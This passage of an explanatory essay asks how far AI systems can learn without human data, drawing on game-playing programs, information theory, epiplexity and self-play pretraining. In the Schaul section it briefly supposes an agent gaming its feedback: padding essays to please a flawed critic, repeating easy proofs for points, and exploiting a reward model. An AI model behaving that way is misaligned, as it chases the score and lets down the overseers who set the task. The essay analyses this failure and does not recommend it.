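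How much practice AlphaZero needed to learn Go is less clear. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the first version of DeepMind's paper reports 21 million training games in 34 hours, while the later version reports 140 million in 13 days. Both figures are for Go alone. AlphaZero used the same general method for each game, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the chess network had no training in shogi.

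AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the rules to work out what position would follow each move. MuZero learned to predict this instead. Its network turns the board or screen into an internal description, then predicts how that description will change after each possible action. The search uses only these predictions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero was still superhuman at the three board games and achieved the best results to date on a collection of Atari video games, whose rules would be much harder to write down.

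Leaving the rules out of MuZero removed one layer of human input from the program. But MuZero still learned by playing real games, in which software applied the rules and reported the score, so its training depended on rules that people had supplied.

### Larger games and more human help

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. In Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, OpenAI's program chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step, and a game lasted about 20,000 steps. Players also see only part of the map. In such a game, a program that starts with random actions will hardly ever beat a competent opponent or find out which of its thousands of actions helped. The best-known programs for such games all had some human help, but the kind of help varied.

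DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, learned partly from recorded human games, so it is not an example of learning from a blank start. It competed in a league of programs that kept adapting to one another. According to DeepMind (2019), all the programs that started the league had already learned to copy human play through supervised learning. During training, AlphaStar also used statistics from human games to guide decisions such as what to build and when. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players.

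OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, learned by self-play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. OpenAI used data from human games only to vary the items that characters carried during training. The paper therefore contradicts the claim, sometimes made and repeated in the 2023 review of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, that the program learned from human examples. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, though this counts the many games that people abandoned as wins for the program.

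OpenAI Five depended on human knowledge in another form. Its developers used their knowledge of the game to write a table of 21 rewards and penalties for things that players generally consider good or bad. The program earned 5 points for winning, 6 for destroying one of the enemy's barracks, and 0.006 for each unit of gold. A character lost 1 point for dying and 0.15 for every second it spent in the wrong part of the map. The program therefore received useful feedback long before it could win. The developers also wrote fixed scripts for some decisions, including which items to buy, and in their acknowledgements they thanked a player for his guides and "builds". They limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters.

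Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the only reward came from winning or losing. The program learned much more slowly, but it still reached a skill rating of 155. A hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs was rated about 105, and the version that beat the world champions was rated 254. At least up to a rating of 155, then, the table of rewards mainly saved time. OpenAI did not run the experiment at full scale, so nobody knows whether the program would have become good enough to beat the champions without the table.

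Minecraft presents a similar difficulty without an opponent. To collect a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools, and dig deep underground, and random actions almost never produce one. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and improves its behaviour by practising on those predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025, reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. The same settings worked on more than 150 other tasks, so the developers did not have to provide another kind of human input by readjusting the learner for each task.

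Its successor, Dreamer 4, went back to human data. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it obtained diamonds without playing the game during training. It learned its world model from recordings instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes these as 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, together with the keys they pressed. The program first copied the players and then improved by practising in the model. The two versions of Dreamer suggest that human examples and practice can partly replace each other. Mistakes made while practising in Minecraft do no harm, but a robot could break things or hurt someone, which is a good reason to start its training from recordings.

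### What made this possible

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. How well the techniques transfer depends on how similar these problems are to games.

All these games run on a computer, which applies the rules exactly and can run many copies at once, so a program can lose millions of times without damaging anything. After training OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues made the bold conjecture that their methods could solve any contest between two opposed teams, provided a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel.

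The score also has to be unambiguous. Under the usual human rules of Go, the score isn't well defined if the players stop before settling the boundaries of their territory. People can agree on who owns what, but AlphaGo Zero had to score millions of games without human help. Its developers therefore trained it with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal version of the rules that gives a result for any final position.

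Finally, the games supplied problems of suitable difficulty. A beginner who only plays a champion loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. Self-play avoids this by keeping the two sides evenly matched. Minecraft's tools have a similar effect, because each one puts the next within reach. A learner trying to rediscover chemistry from scratch would have no such opponent, so it would need another source of problems that were neither too easy nor too hard.

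Self-play is so reliable in games such as Go for a mathematical reason. These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Such a game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Because the game is zero-sum, an opponent who departs from equilibrium cannot lower the average result of a player who keeps to it. A program that plays an equilibrium strategy therefore does not need to have played against humans. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) states that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computation and memory, but that this guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate.

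### Partners with different conventions

Cooperation often depends on a choice that is arbitrary but shared. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. A program that learns only with copies of itself will settle on some convention, but it can't work out from the rules which one people use.

Learning without human examples can go wrong in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, writing down their moves in secret and then carrying them out at the same time. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they must guess what a potential ally will do.

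Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA to play the board game Diplomacy with no human data. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so DORA searched for new moves by making small changes to ones that already looked good. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players with an average score of 78 per cent after a correction for luck. The large number of possible actions therefore did not prevent DORA from learning from scratch.

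The results with seven players were very different. In these games, one program played against six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the lone one would score one seventh, or about 14.3 per cent. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games. HumanDNVI-NPU started from human games and then improved by self-play.

| Lone program | Six others | Lone program's score |
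|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did poorly among programs that played like people, and those programs did even worse among copies of DORA. Two runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting point also cooperated poorly with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can produce several styles of play, each of which works well among players who share it but not with the others. HumanDNVI-NPU did best among the human-like programs, which suggests that starting from human games gave it the right conventions to build on. The researchers used the human-like programs as stand-ins for people in the seven-player tests, so the results don't directly measure how DORA would do against humans.

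Similar problems occur in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Players who know each other can agree that a hint about a card's colour also means "play this card now". A program training with copies of itself may develop an equally good code that a human partner can't read. Researchers call the ability to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner zero-shot coordination. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* cites several studies in which simple forms of self-play did badly at this in Hanabi. Its remedy for Diplomacy is to let a program improve by self-play while keeping its choices close to how people play, which again requires human data.

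More computation would not solve this problem, because the missing knowledge is about how other players happen to behave. The same paper notes that programs left to cooperate over an open communication channel would almost certainly not arrive at English. This is strong evidence against self-play alone meeting the same-facts standard for epistemic parity. It is weaker evidence against self-play meeting the equal-use standard, since copies of DORA played very well together. A learner that could watch people, or play with them, might pick up their conventions without recorded examples.

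### Odd strategies that beat strong programs

Even in Go, where the theory favours self-play, the programs are less reliable than their ratings suggest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by drawing it into serious blunders, without playing good Go. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help.

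The mathematical guarantee applies only to a program that has reached an equilibrium, and real training stops short of one. A program that plays copies of itself faces only the strategies those copies use. If none of them ever tries a certain unusual plan, a poor response to that plan never loses a training game, so training doesn't correct it. DORA had this weakness in two-player Diplomacy, where it was stronger than the best humans but lost 90.5 per cent of its games against a program trained to exploit it. One way to make training opponents more varied is to include programs meant to beat particular others, as AlphaStar's league did.

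Attempts to fix the problem have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a program that uses a vision transformer instead of the kind of network used by KataGo and similar programs. The new program reached professional level, but a similar attack still worked. The original attack also beats several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

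Learning without human examples may not be to blame. The 2024 paper suggests that the cause may be either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general, and if it is deep learning, adding human games might not help. But human amateurs can beat the attacking program at ordinary Go, and KataGo, which is far stronger than those amateurs, had not learned in training how to deal with it.

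## How much can a closed system learn by computing alone?

AlphaGo Zero was a closed system, meaning that it received nothing from outside once its training began, yet it found moves that no professional had known. Go suits closed systems unusually well, because the rules determine which side can force a win from any position. But a short mathematical argument seems to show that a closed system can't learn anything new, even in Go.

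### The argument that computing adds nothing

One version of the argument uses mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose that *W* is the result of a coin toss, and *X* is a blurred photograph that shows the right face nine times out of ten. *X* then carries about 0.53 bits about *W*, out of a possible 1. Someone may sharpen the photograph, describe it in words or run it through a neural network. If *Y* is the result, the data-processing inequality is

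*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I* stands for mutual information. In plain terms, nothing anyone does to the photograph can make it reveal more about the coin than it did at the start. For a closed system, *X* is everything it contained when training began, and *Y* is everything it works out afterwards.

The other version uses algorithmic information, or Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string and then stops, written *K*(*x*) for a string *x*. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can print them, so their algorithmic information is small. For a program *f* that runs on an input *x*,

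*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

where *c* is a fixed constant. A program's output therefore has no more algorithmic information than the program and its input, apart from that constant. The reason is simple: one way to print the output is to store short descriptions of the program and the input, and run one on the other. Every later state of a closed system follows from its first state in this way. The only other thing one needs to know is how many steps it has run, and the number one billion takes only about 30 bits to write down. A source of true random numbers would get round this bound, but the extra bits would be noise.

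The rules of chess and the training algorithm for DeepMind's AlphaZero make up a fairly short program, so the trained network can't contain much more information than that, even though it takes up megabytes. Taken literally, this means that AlphaZero learned almost nothing about chess. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think this is clearly wrong, since the network had learned about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. They accept the mathematics but argue that it measures the wrong thing.

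### What a limited learner gains

Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computation. Such an observer could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules, so a list of those moves would teach it nothing, although a real player would learn a great deal from it. The same is true of arithmetic. Finding that 8,051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97 requires no further information, but it takes most people a while. For suitable numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method on an ordinary computer would find the prime factors in a reasonable time. Anyone who obtained those factors would have learned something, even if the inequalities imply otherwise.

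Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a limited learner can gain from data, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Take some data *X* and a limit *T* on computing time. Many programs could assign probabilities to the possible data within that time. Let *P*\* be the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. It is the same penalty as in pretraining, with logarithms to base 2. The epiplexity of the data is |*P*\*|, the length of the best program. For that program, the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random to a learner with that much computation.

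A record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict it better than a very short one that gives heads a probability of one half every time. The string 010101… also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Epiplexity is high only when a learner needs a long program to capture the patterns it can find. Researchers can estimate it roughly by training a neural network on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

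Computing can create epiplexity, but it doesn't always. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as they were given more computation, and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are almost equally simple, and generating their data took the same amount of computation, so a closed system that produces its own training data can easily use its computation to produce data that is trivial or impossible to learn.

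The structure in rule 54's data also depends on the model learning from it. Models that had to predict the final row directly seem to have learned to recognise recurring shapes, such as "gliders" that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. A model that could write out the intermediate steps did worse at first. With enough computation it suddenly overtook them, probably by learning to apply the rule 48 times, and its epiplexity fell sharply because that solution is so short. Chess concepts may be similar. A player who could search every line to the end would have no use for the idea of a weak pawn, which is a shortcut for players who can't. Much of human knowledge probably consists of such shortcuts, and a closed system could discover its own.

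Rearranging existing data can change what a model learns, even though in classical information theory it doesn't change how much information the data contains. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of human chess games. Some models saw the moves first and then the final position. Others saw the final position first, which makes the moves harder to predict. The second group did about as well as the first on chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

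This reply works for mathematics, games and algorithms, where everything worth knowing follows from premises the learner already has, but not for other fields. Epiplexity measures structure regardless of its subject, and Finzi and colleagues warn that a model may have learned a lot of structure but nothing relevant to a particular task. A learner with limited computation may extract less information about *W* than *X* contains, but the data-processing inequality still prevents it from extracting more. If *X* contains no information about *W*, neither does anything the learner computes from *X*.

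### Two worlds that look the same from inside

A closed system cannot learn by computing alone any fact that has left no trace in it, such as which of two towns became a country's capital. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) calls such facts "contingent information", as opposed to patterns that many kinds of data share. Suppose two worlds differ only in such facts, and each contains a closed system with the same program, starting data and computing power. Both systems would run the same computation and name the same town as the capital, so one of them would be wrong.

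Now suppose there are *n* yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. There are 2ⁿ possible worlds, and any complete set of answers is right in exactly one of them, so the system gets all *n* right with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is 1 in 1,048,576. On average it gets ten of the twenty right, the same as it would by tossing a coin.

Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a longer computation also gives the same result in every world. Choosing the answers at random doesn't help either, because a random set of answers has the same chance of being right as any other. The system could print all 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and one of them would be completely correct, but it would have no way to tell which.

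If the system receives *k* bits of information about the twenty facts, its chance of getting them all right can rise to 1 in 2²⁰⁻ᵏ. That is 1 in 256 with 12 bits, and certainty with 20 well-chosen bits.

The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, and many real facts aren't. The melting points of a million compounds all depend on the same few laws of physics, so a system that knew those laws could in principle calculate them with much less evidence than a million measurements. The outcomes of a thousand battles have much less in common. Nobody knows how many independent bits human knowledge contains, but a single chapter of a history book surely contains more than twenty.

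A closed system that starts blank therefore can't meet the same-facts standard of parity, however much computing power it has. It can't meet the equal-use standard either, except in subjects such as mathematics. A system that doesn't know how human bodies work can't be a useful doctor, even if it has worked out in detail how many imaginary bodies would work.

### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about closed systems. His paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) considers an agent that learns inside a closed system while an outside observer judges its performance. The observer's verdicts can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from a substitute that was there from the start, such as a reward function or a critic (a program that grades its output). Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability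 the observer wants if its feedback is informative and aligned with the observer's wishes, its experience covers a broad enough range, and it has enough capacity and computing power.

His example is a system for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The system contains a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns one point each time the checker accepts a new proof of a statement in the collection. It can also store lemmas, smaller results that help to prove larger ones. As these accumulate, the agent might prove more and more of the collection, until it proves the Riemann hypothesis and the observer stops it.

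Schaul admits that this example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because software can check a proof. But a checker establishes only that a proof is valid, not that anyone wanted it. Read literally, the reward in his example gives as much credit for a tenth proof of an easy theorem as for the first proof of a hard one, so an agent might keep earning points with minor variations on easy proofs without making progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

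Feedback can drift much further from what the observer wanted when no checker exists. Suppose a critic learned to grade essays from examples in which the better ones happened to be longer. An agent that trains against it may write very long essays, and its scores inside the system will keep rising while the observer's opinion of it falls. Schaul pointed out that reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct behaviour but can't correct the feedback itself. He didn't think any existing way of training language models would work in a closed system. Predicting the next token can't take a model beyond its training data, human preferences have to come from outside, and an agent can exploit the weaknesses of a reward model that imitates those preferences.

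For contingent facts, the problem is worse than drift. A critic inside the system is the same in both of the worlds described above, so it approves the same answers in both and misleads the agent in at least one. A critic would work only if its designer had already put the facts into it. Schaul's claim about "any desired capability" is therefore correct but weaker than it sounds, because for factual knowledge the first condition requires the information that the system lacks.

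Broad coverage is a separate requirement, because feedback can only rank what an agent tries. KataGo received the correct result of every training game, but it still lost to an odd strategy that it had not learned to answer. Schaul expects that an agent learning from its own language would struggle to keep its output from narrowing. To make broad coverage plausible, he imagines an agent that starts with a very broad, "internet-like" range of language. His closed system may therefore begin with an enormous amount of human-supplied data, even if it receives none later. A system that started without this data would have to find that range for itself.

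Schaul proposes having the agent play many "language games", each with its own rules and way of keeping score. A reliable scoring rule is easier to write for one narrow game than for language as a whole. Something still has to choose the games, but Schaul thinks this is easier than grading every answer, partly because one can judge a game by its effects after the agent has played it for a while. The agent could also invent new games, though he concedes that the larger task of improving by inventing and playing games has no well-defined feedback of its own.

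Schaul says little about the third condition because he considers a lack of computing power a temporary obstacle if computers keep improving exponentially, which is too optimistic for some problems. In another of their experiments, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells from models that had to predict the output of rule 30. The computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the models were trying every possible combination, so doubling the computing power is only enough to deal with one more hidden cell. Most of mathematics is probably not this hard, because it contains patterns that a learner can exploit. But nobody can say in advance whether proving a given theorem requires only a better idea or more steps than any computer could take.

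Schaul asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers, beginning with Socrates and his disciples, that deliberates undisturbed for millennia. They might well work out calculus, non-Euclidean geometry and much of modern logic, but they would not find out that Jupiter has four large moons or that potatoes grow in Peru.

### How little evidence would be enough?

A small telescope would have shown the philosophers Jupiter's moons within a few nights. An almost closed machine might likewise learn a great deal from a few observations. The best-known argument for this is Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern that seems aimed at the Earth. The pattern forms a grid of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. Scientists eventually work out that it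 is a picture of a universe with five spatial dimensions. More grids follow every ten years, and from these they infer much of that universe's physics.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

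He accepts that a new bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repeated bits add nothing, and a bit gives no information about a quantity with which it is completely uncorrelated. But he thinks people greatly underestimate how much can be learned within these limits. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of inference that would need infinite computing power, each hypothesis starts with a probability that halves for every extra bit in the program that describes it. So if a theory takes 8,000 bits to write down, about 8,000 bits of perfectly relevant evidence could be enough to single it out. The figure is invented for illustration, but it is only about a five-hundredth of the bits in the first grid.

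But most bits aren't perfectly relevant. The blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, made this point in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on in a dark room produces a lot of data but not much information. The first few frames of a falling apple might show that the world contains solid objects in three dimensions and that they accelerate as they fall, but the two-thousandth frame would add almost nothing.

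The frames also contain almost no sign that masses attract each other. If two apples weighing 0.1 kilograms each fall side by side, half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. titotal estimates that this force would move them by about a tenth of a nanometre in ten seconds. That estimate divides the force by the mass incorrectly, and the correct figure is a little over one nanometre, but this is still far too small to see. In a picture a metre wide and a thousand pixels across, one pixel is several hundred thousand times larger than that movement.

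Other explanations would fit the frames at least as well. The camera might be in a steadily accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. To measure the attraction between objects on Earth, Henry Cavendish needed a special balance, a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Evidence for general relativity is even harder to get, and includes the bending of starlight by about one two-thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun. titotal also asks readers what an AI could infer from two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

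Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that titotal is attacking a stronger claim than the one in the story. titotal takes the passage to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a fairly high probability, but Yudkowsky says only that it would be considering the theory. For something as slow as a falling apple, Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same motion to within any webcam's precision, so the frames can't rule out either. The ranking then depends on which theory is simpler, and curved geometry might seem quite simple to a mind that had explored all of mathematics. The spaceship also helps Yudkowsky's case more than titotal's. Einstein developed general relativity from the idea that, in a small enough region, gravity is indistinguishable from steady acceleration, so an AI that took the spaceship seriously would already have one of the theory's main ideas.

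titotal has a good answer to this. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without having deduced anything, and what matters is whether the knowledge is good enough to act on. An AI that had general relativity on a long list of possible theories could not yet use it to correct the clocks on navigation satellites. In the terms of the two-worlds example, it would have printed many sets of answers without knowing which was right.

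The story itself supports titotal here. After ten years of work on the first grid, the world's best scientists have two rival theories, and the first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to decide between them. The third grid forces a major revision of the winning theory. When the humans gain access to the aliens' version of the Internet, they read its physics papers and learn from experiments the aliens have already done. They also start with their own mathematics, physics and biology, which a blank machine would not have.

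titotal is more convincing about the three frames, but the two are not so far apart on the general question. titotal grants that an AI could find the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same observations, and insists only that it could not do without the experiments. How many it would need depends on the subject. A law of physics is short and holds everywhere, so a small number of well-designed experiments might be enough to establish it. History offers no such saving, because a learner needs at least one bit of evidence for each independent yes-or-no fact about the past.

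## Can a model learn to predict human text without seeing any?

A page of English records facts that a closed system can't work out, but it also contains patterns that occur in many other kinds of data. For example, words repeat, opened brackets get closed, and lists keep the same format. In September 2026, Cowsik and colleagues tested whether a model could learn such patterns without human data and then use them to predict human text. Two neural networks started with random parameters. One wrote computer programs, and the other learned to predict their output. The second network became better at predicting web pages, photographs, speech and human DNA without training on any of them. It still predicted English far less accurately than an ordinary model of similar size.

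### One round of self-play

The generator is the network that writes the programs. Its programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that could run any program if it had enough time and memory. The machine has a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer to the current cell. Eight instructions move the pointer, raise or lower the number by one, begin or end a loop, and read or print a number. In the program `+[.++]`, each plus sign adds 1 to the current cell, the full stop prints it, and the brackets repeat whatever is between them until the cell holds 0. The program prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the machine stops it.

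Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts for common combinations of instructions. They also had the machine ignore unmatched brackets and halt programs that take too long, so that every string of instructions would run. This matters for a system that starts with no knowledge, because even a random string then produces some output to learn from.

The second network, the learner, reads the output one byte at a time and predicts the next. It trains like a language model in pretraining, except that its tokens are bytes.

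The generator needs a reward for writing programs whose output is worth learning from. The researchers first considered rewarding output that the learner finds hard to predict, but this could fill the training data with noise. A program can read random numbers and print them, and the learner will never get better at predicting those.

They chose a reward that depends on what the learner has recently managed to learn:

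*r* = |⟨∇*L*(*y*), *P* ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here *L*(*y*) is the learner's average error on the output *y*, and its gradient ∇*L*(*y*) lists how quickly that error would change if each parameter increased. θ_now is the learner's current parameters, and θ_past is what they were halfway through the training so far. *P* rescales each difference the same way the training algorithm does. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

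Suppose the learner has only two parameters, which have risen by 2 and 1 since the halfway point, and ignore *P*. The differences are then −2 and −1. An output with the gradient (−0.5, −0.2) earns |1 + 0.2| = 1.2, because raising both parameters further would reduce the error on it. An output the learner has already mastered has a gradient close to zero, so it earns almost nothing. Noise can have a large gradient, such as (0.5, −1), but this earns |−1 + 1| = 0, because it points in a direction unrelated to the learner's progress. With a million parameters, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so noise rarely earns much.

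At the end of the round, the learner takes one training step to predict the outputs better, and the generator takes one to make high-reward programs more likely. As in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each reward counts relative to the group's average. A penalty limits how far the generator moves from choosing instructions at random. Each round also includes some older programs, so that the generator doesn't forget them, and copies of successful programs with one instruction changed, added or removed.

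The generator wrote about a thousand new programs per round. Within 512 rounds, it had written some that print Fibonacci numbers, powers of 3, and quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these four kinds of sequence among 164 million programs made of randomly chosen instructions.

### What the learner could predict

To test the learner on other kinds of data, the researchers converted the data into bytes. For example, a photograph became a list of colour values, and a melody became a list of notes, one for each sixteenth of a bar in common time. The learner then predicted each byte from the ones before it, without further training. Its score is the average penalty per byte, calculated as in pretraining but with logarithms to base 2. Lower scores are better, and giving equal probability to all 256 possible bytes scores 8 bits per byte.

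These are the scores of learners with 1 million parameters, after self-play and after training on random programs. Each score is based on the averaged predictions of four learners.

| Data | Self-play | Random programs |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Program code in C | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 3.38 | 7.39 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Speech (8-bit recordings) | 2.27 | 3.93 |
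| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The DNA data contains only eight different symbols, so a learner that used only this fact to make predictions would score 3. After training on random programs, the learner seems to have done little more than that. After self-play, it found some further structure in the DNA and a great deal in the melodies.

A score of 5.34 on English is still poor. A predictor that used only the frequency of each character in English would score between 4 and 5. The file-compression program gzip, which also starts without any information about English, usually shrinks English text to a little over a third of its size, or about 3 bits per byte. It can look back over eight times as much text as the learner, which gives it an advantage.

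In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained small models, with about 0.4 to 20 million parameters, to predict real data byte by byte. The best of those trained on 165 gigabytes of text compressed unfamiliar text better than gzip, even when the compressed size included the model itself. These models presumably needed fewer than 3 bits per byte, compared with 5.34 after self-play. The gap is probably smaller for the larger self-play models, because they predicted text better than the 1-million-parameter ones.

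But the ordinary models were less versatile. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that theirs could not beat standard compression programs on kinds of data missing from their training, so a model trained on text was little help in compressing sound. The self-play learner is weak at English, but it has at least some skill with every kind of data in the table except the random bytes.

### How the error falls with more computation

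For their main experiment, Cowsik and colleagues trained models with up to 24.4 million parameters on as many as 34.36 billion self-made tokens, each one byte long. They recorded the lowest error reached with each amount of computation *C*, then fitted a curve for each kind of data:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

*E* is the error the curve approaches but never reaches, and the second term is the part of the error that more computation can remove. The exponent α determines how fast this part shrinks. For English web pages, α is 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of it, and removing half takes about 280 times as much.

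The published exponents for ordinary training on text are between 0.048 and 0.099. Comparing exponents doesn't show that self-play teaches English faster than English text does, because an exponent describes how quickly a model approaches its own value of *E*, which can be much higher for one method than for another. The fitted exponents also aren't very precise. The same photographs gave an exponent of 0.066 or 0.145, depending on the order in which their colour values were listed, although the order made no appreciable difference to how well the learner predicted them.

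The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate partly by checking which gave the lowest error on web pages and DNA. This slightly weakens the claim to have used "zero data", particularly for those two kinds of data. But this tuning can't have taught the learner much about English, because choosing one of a thousand combinations of settings conveys at most ten bits.

They also picked their reward after trying several at small scale. Rewarding the generator for how much the learner's error actually fell after a training step gave a score of 7.40 on English, hardly better than with random programs. Removing the absolute value from the chosen reward improved the English score to 5.06 but worsened the scores on photographs, speech and DNA. Reversing the sign of the reward gave 10.62, worse than guessing evenly.

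Another of these tests casts some doubt on why the method works. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, so that a program's reward was unrelated to its output, the score on English was 5.96. They point out that this is clearly worse than 5.34. But it is also much better than the 7.75 from random programs, so about three-quarters of the improvement on English remained without a meaningful reward. The rest of the procedure, such as reusing and altering older programs, may account for much of the improvement. The reward mattered more for photographs, where only a little over a third of the improvement remained.

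At larger scales, models trained on random programs improved much more slowly than those trained by self-play. Models trained on artificial grammars were more competitive. These were probabilistic context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others, each with a certain probability. For example, a rule might replace S with "a S b", which puts one phrase inside another. Each training sequence contained strings generated by a new random grammar.

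The grammars gave better results than self-play on text and code, but worse results on images, music and speech. So among the methods compared, the best preparation for human text was a kind of data that people had chosen because they knew that language has nested phrases. That choice is very little human input compared with a library of human writing, but it helped more with text than letting the generator search for useful programs itself.

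Cowsik and colleagues also tested in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples without changing any parameters. For addition, the learner saw several examples such as 0, 12, 30, 42, where 0 marks the start of an example and 42 is the sum, and then a new pair of numbers to add. It began to get the last four binary digits of the answer right after about four examples, and the first four after about eight. It also learned to find the larger or smaller of several numbers. With enough examples, it nearly always succeeded at reversing a string, looking up the value paired with a given key, and tracking a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. The grammar-trained models did well only at looking up values, and those trained on random programs showed little sign of in-context learning.

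This is better evidence of a general ability than the scores on English. A model could predict web pages slightly better just by learning that recent characters tend to recur, but that would not help it add two numbers it hadn't seen together.

### What more computation can't supply

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by changing a standard formula for the error of a language model. The usual version has one term for the number of parameters and one for the amount of training data. They split the second term in two:

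*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*_c^β + *C*/*D*_u^γ

*E* is now the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, *N* is the number of parameters, *D*_c is the amount of contingent information available to the model, and *D*_u is the amount of universal structure. *A*, *B*, *C* and the exponents are constants, so *C* no longer stands for computation. In English, the frequency of "the" is contingent, as is the fact that *q* is usually followed by *u*. The tendency of a word that has just appeared to appear again is closer to universal.

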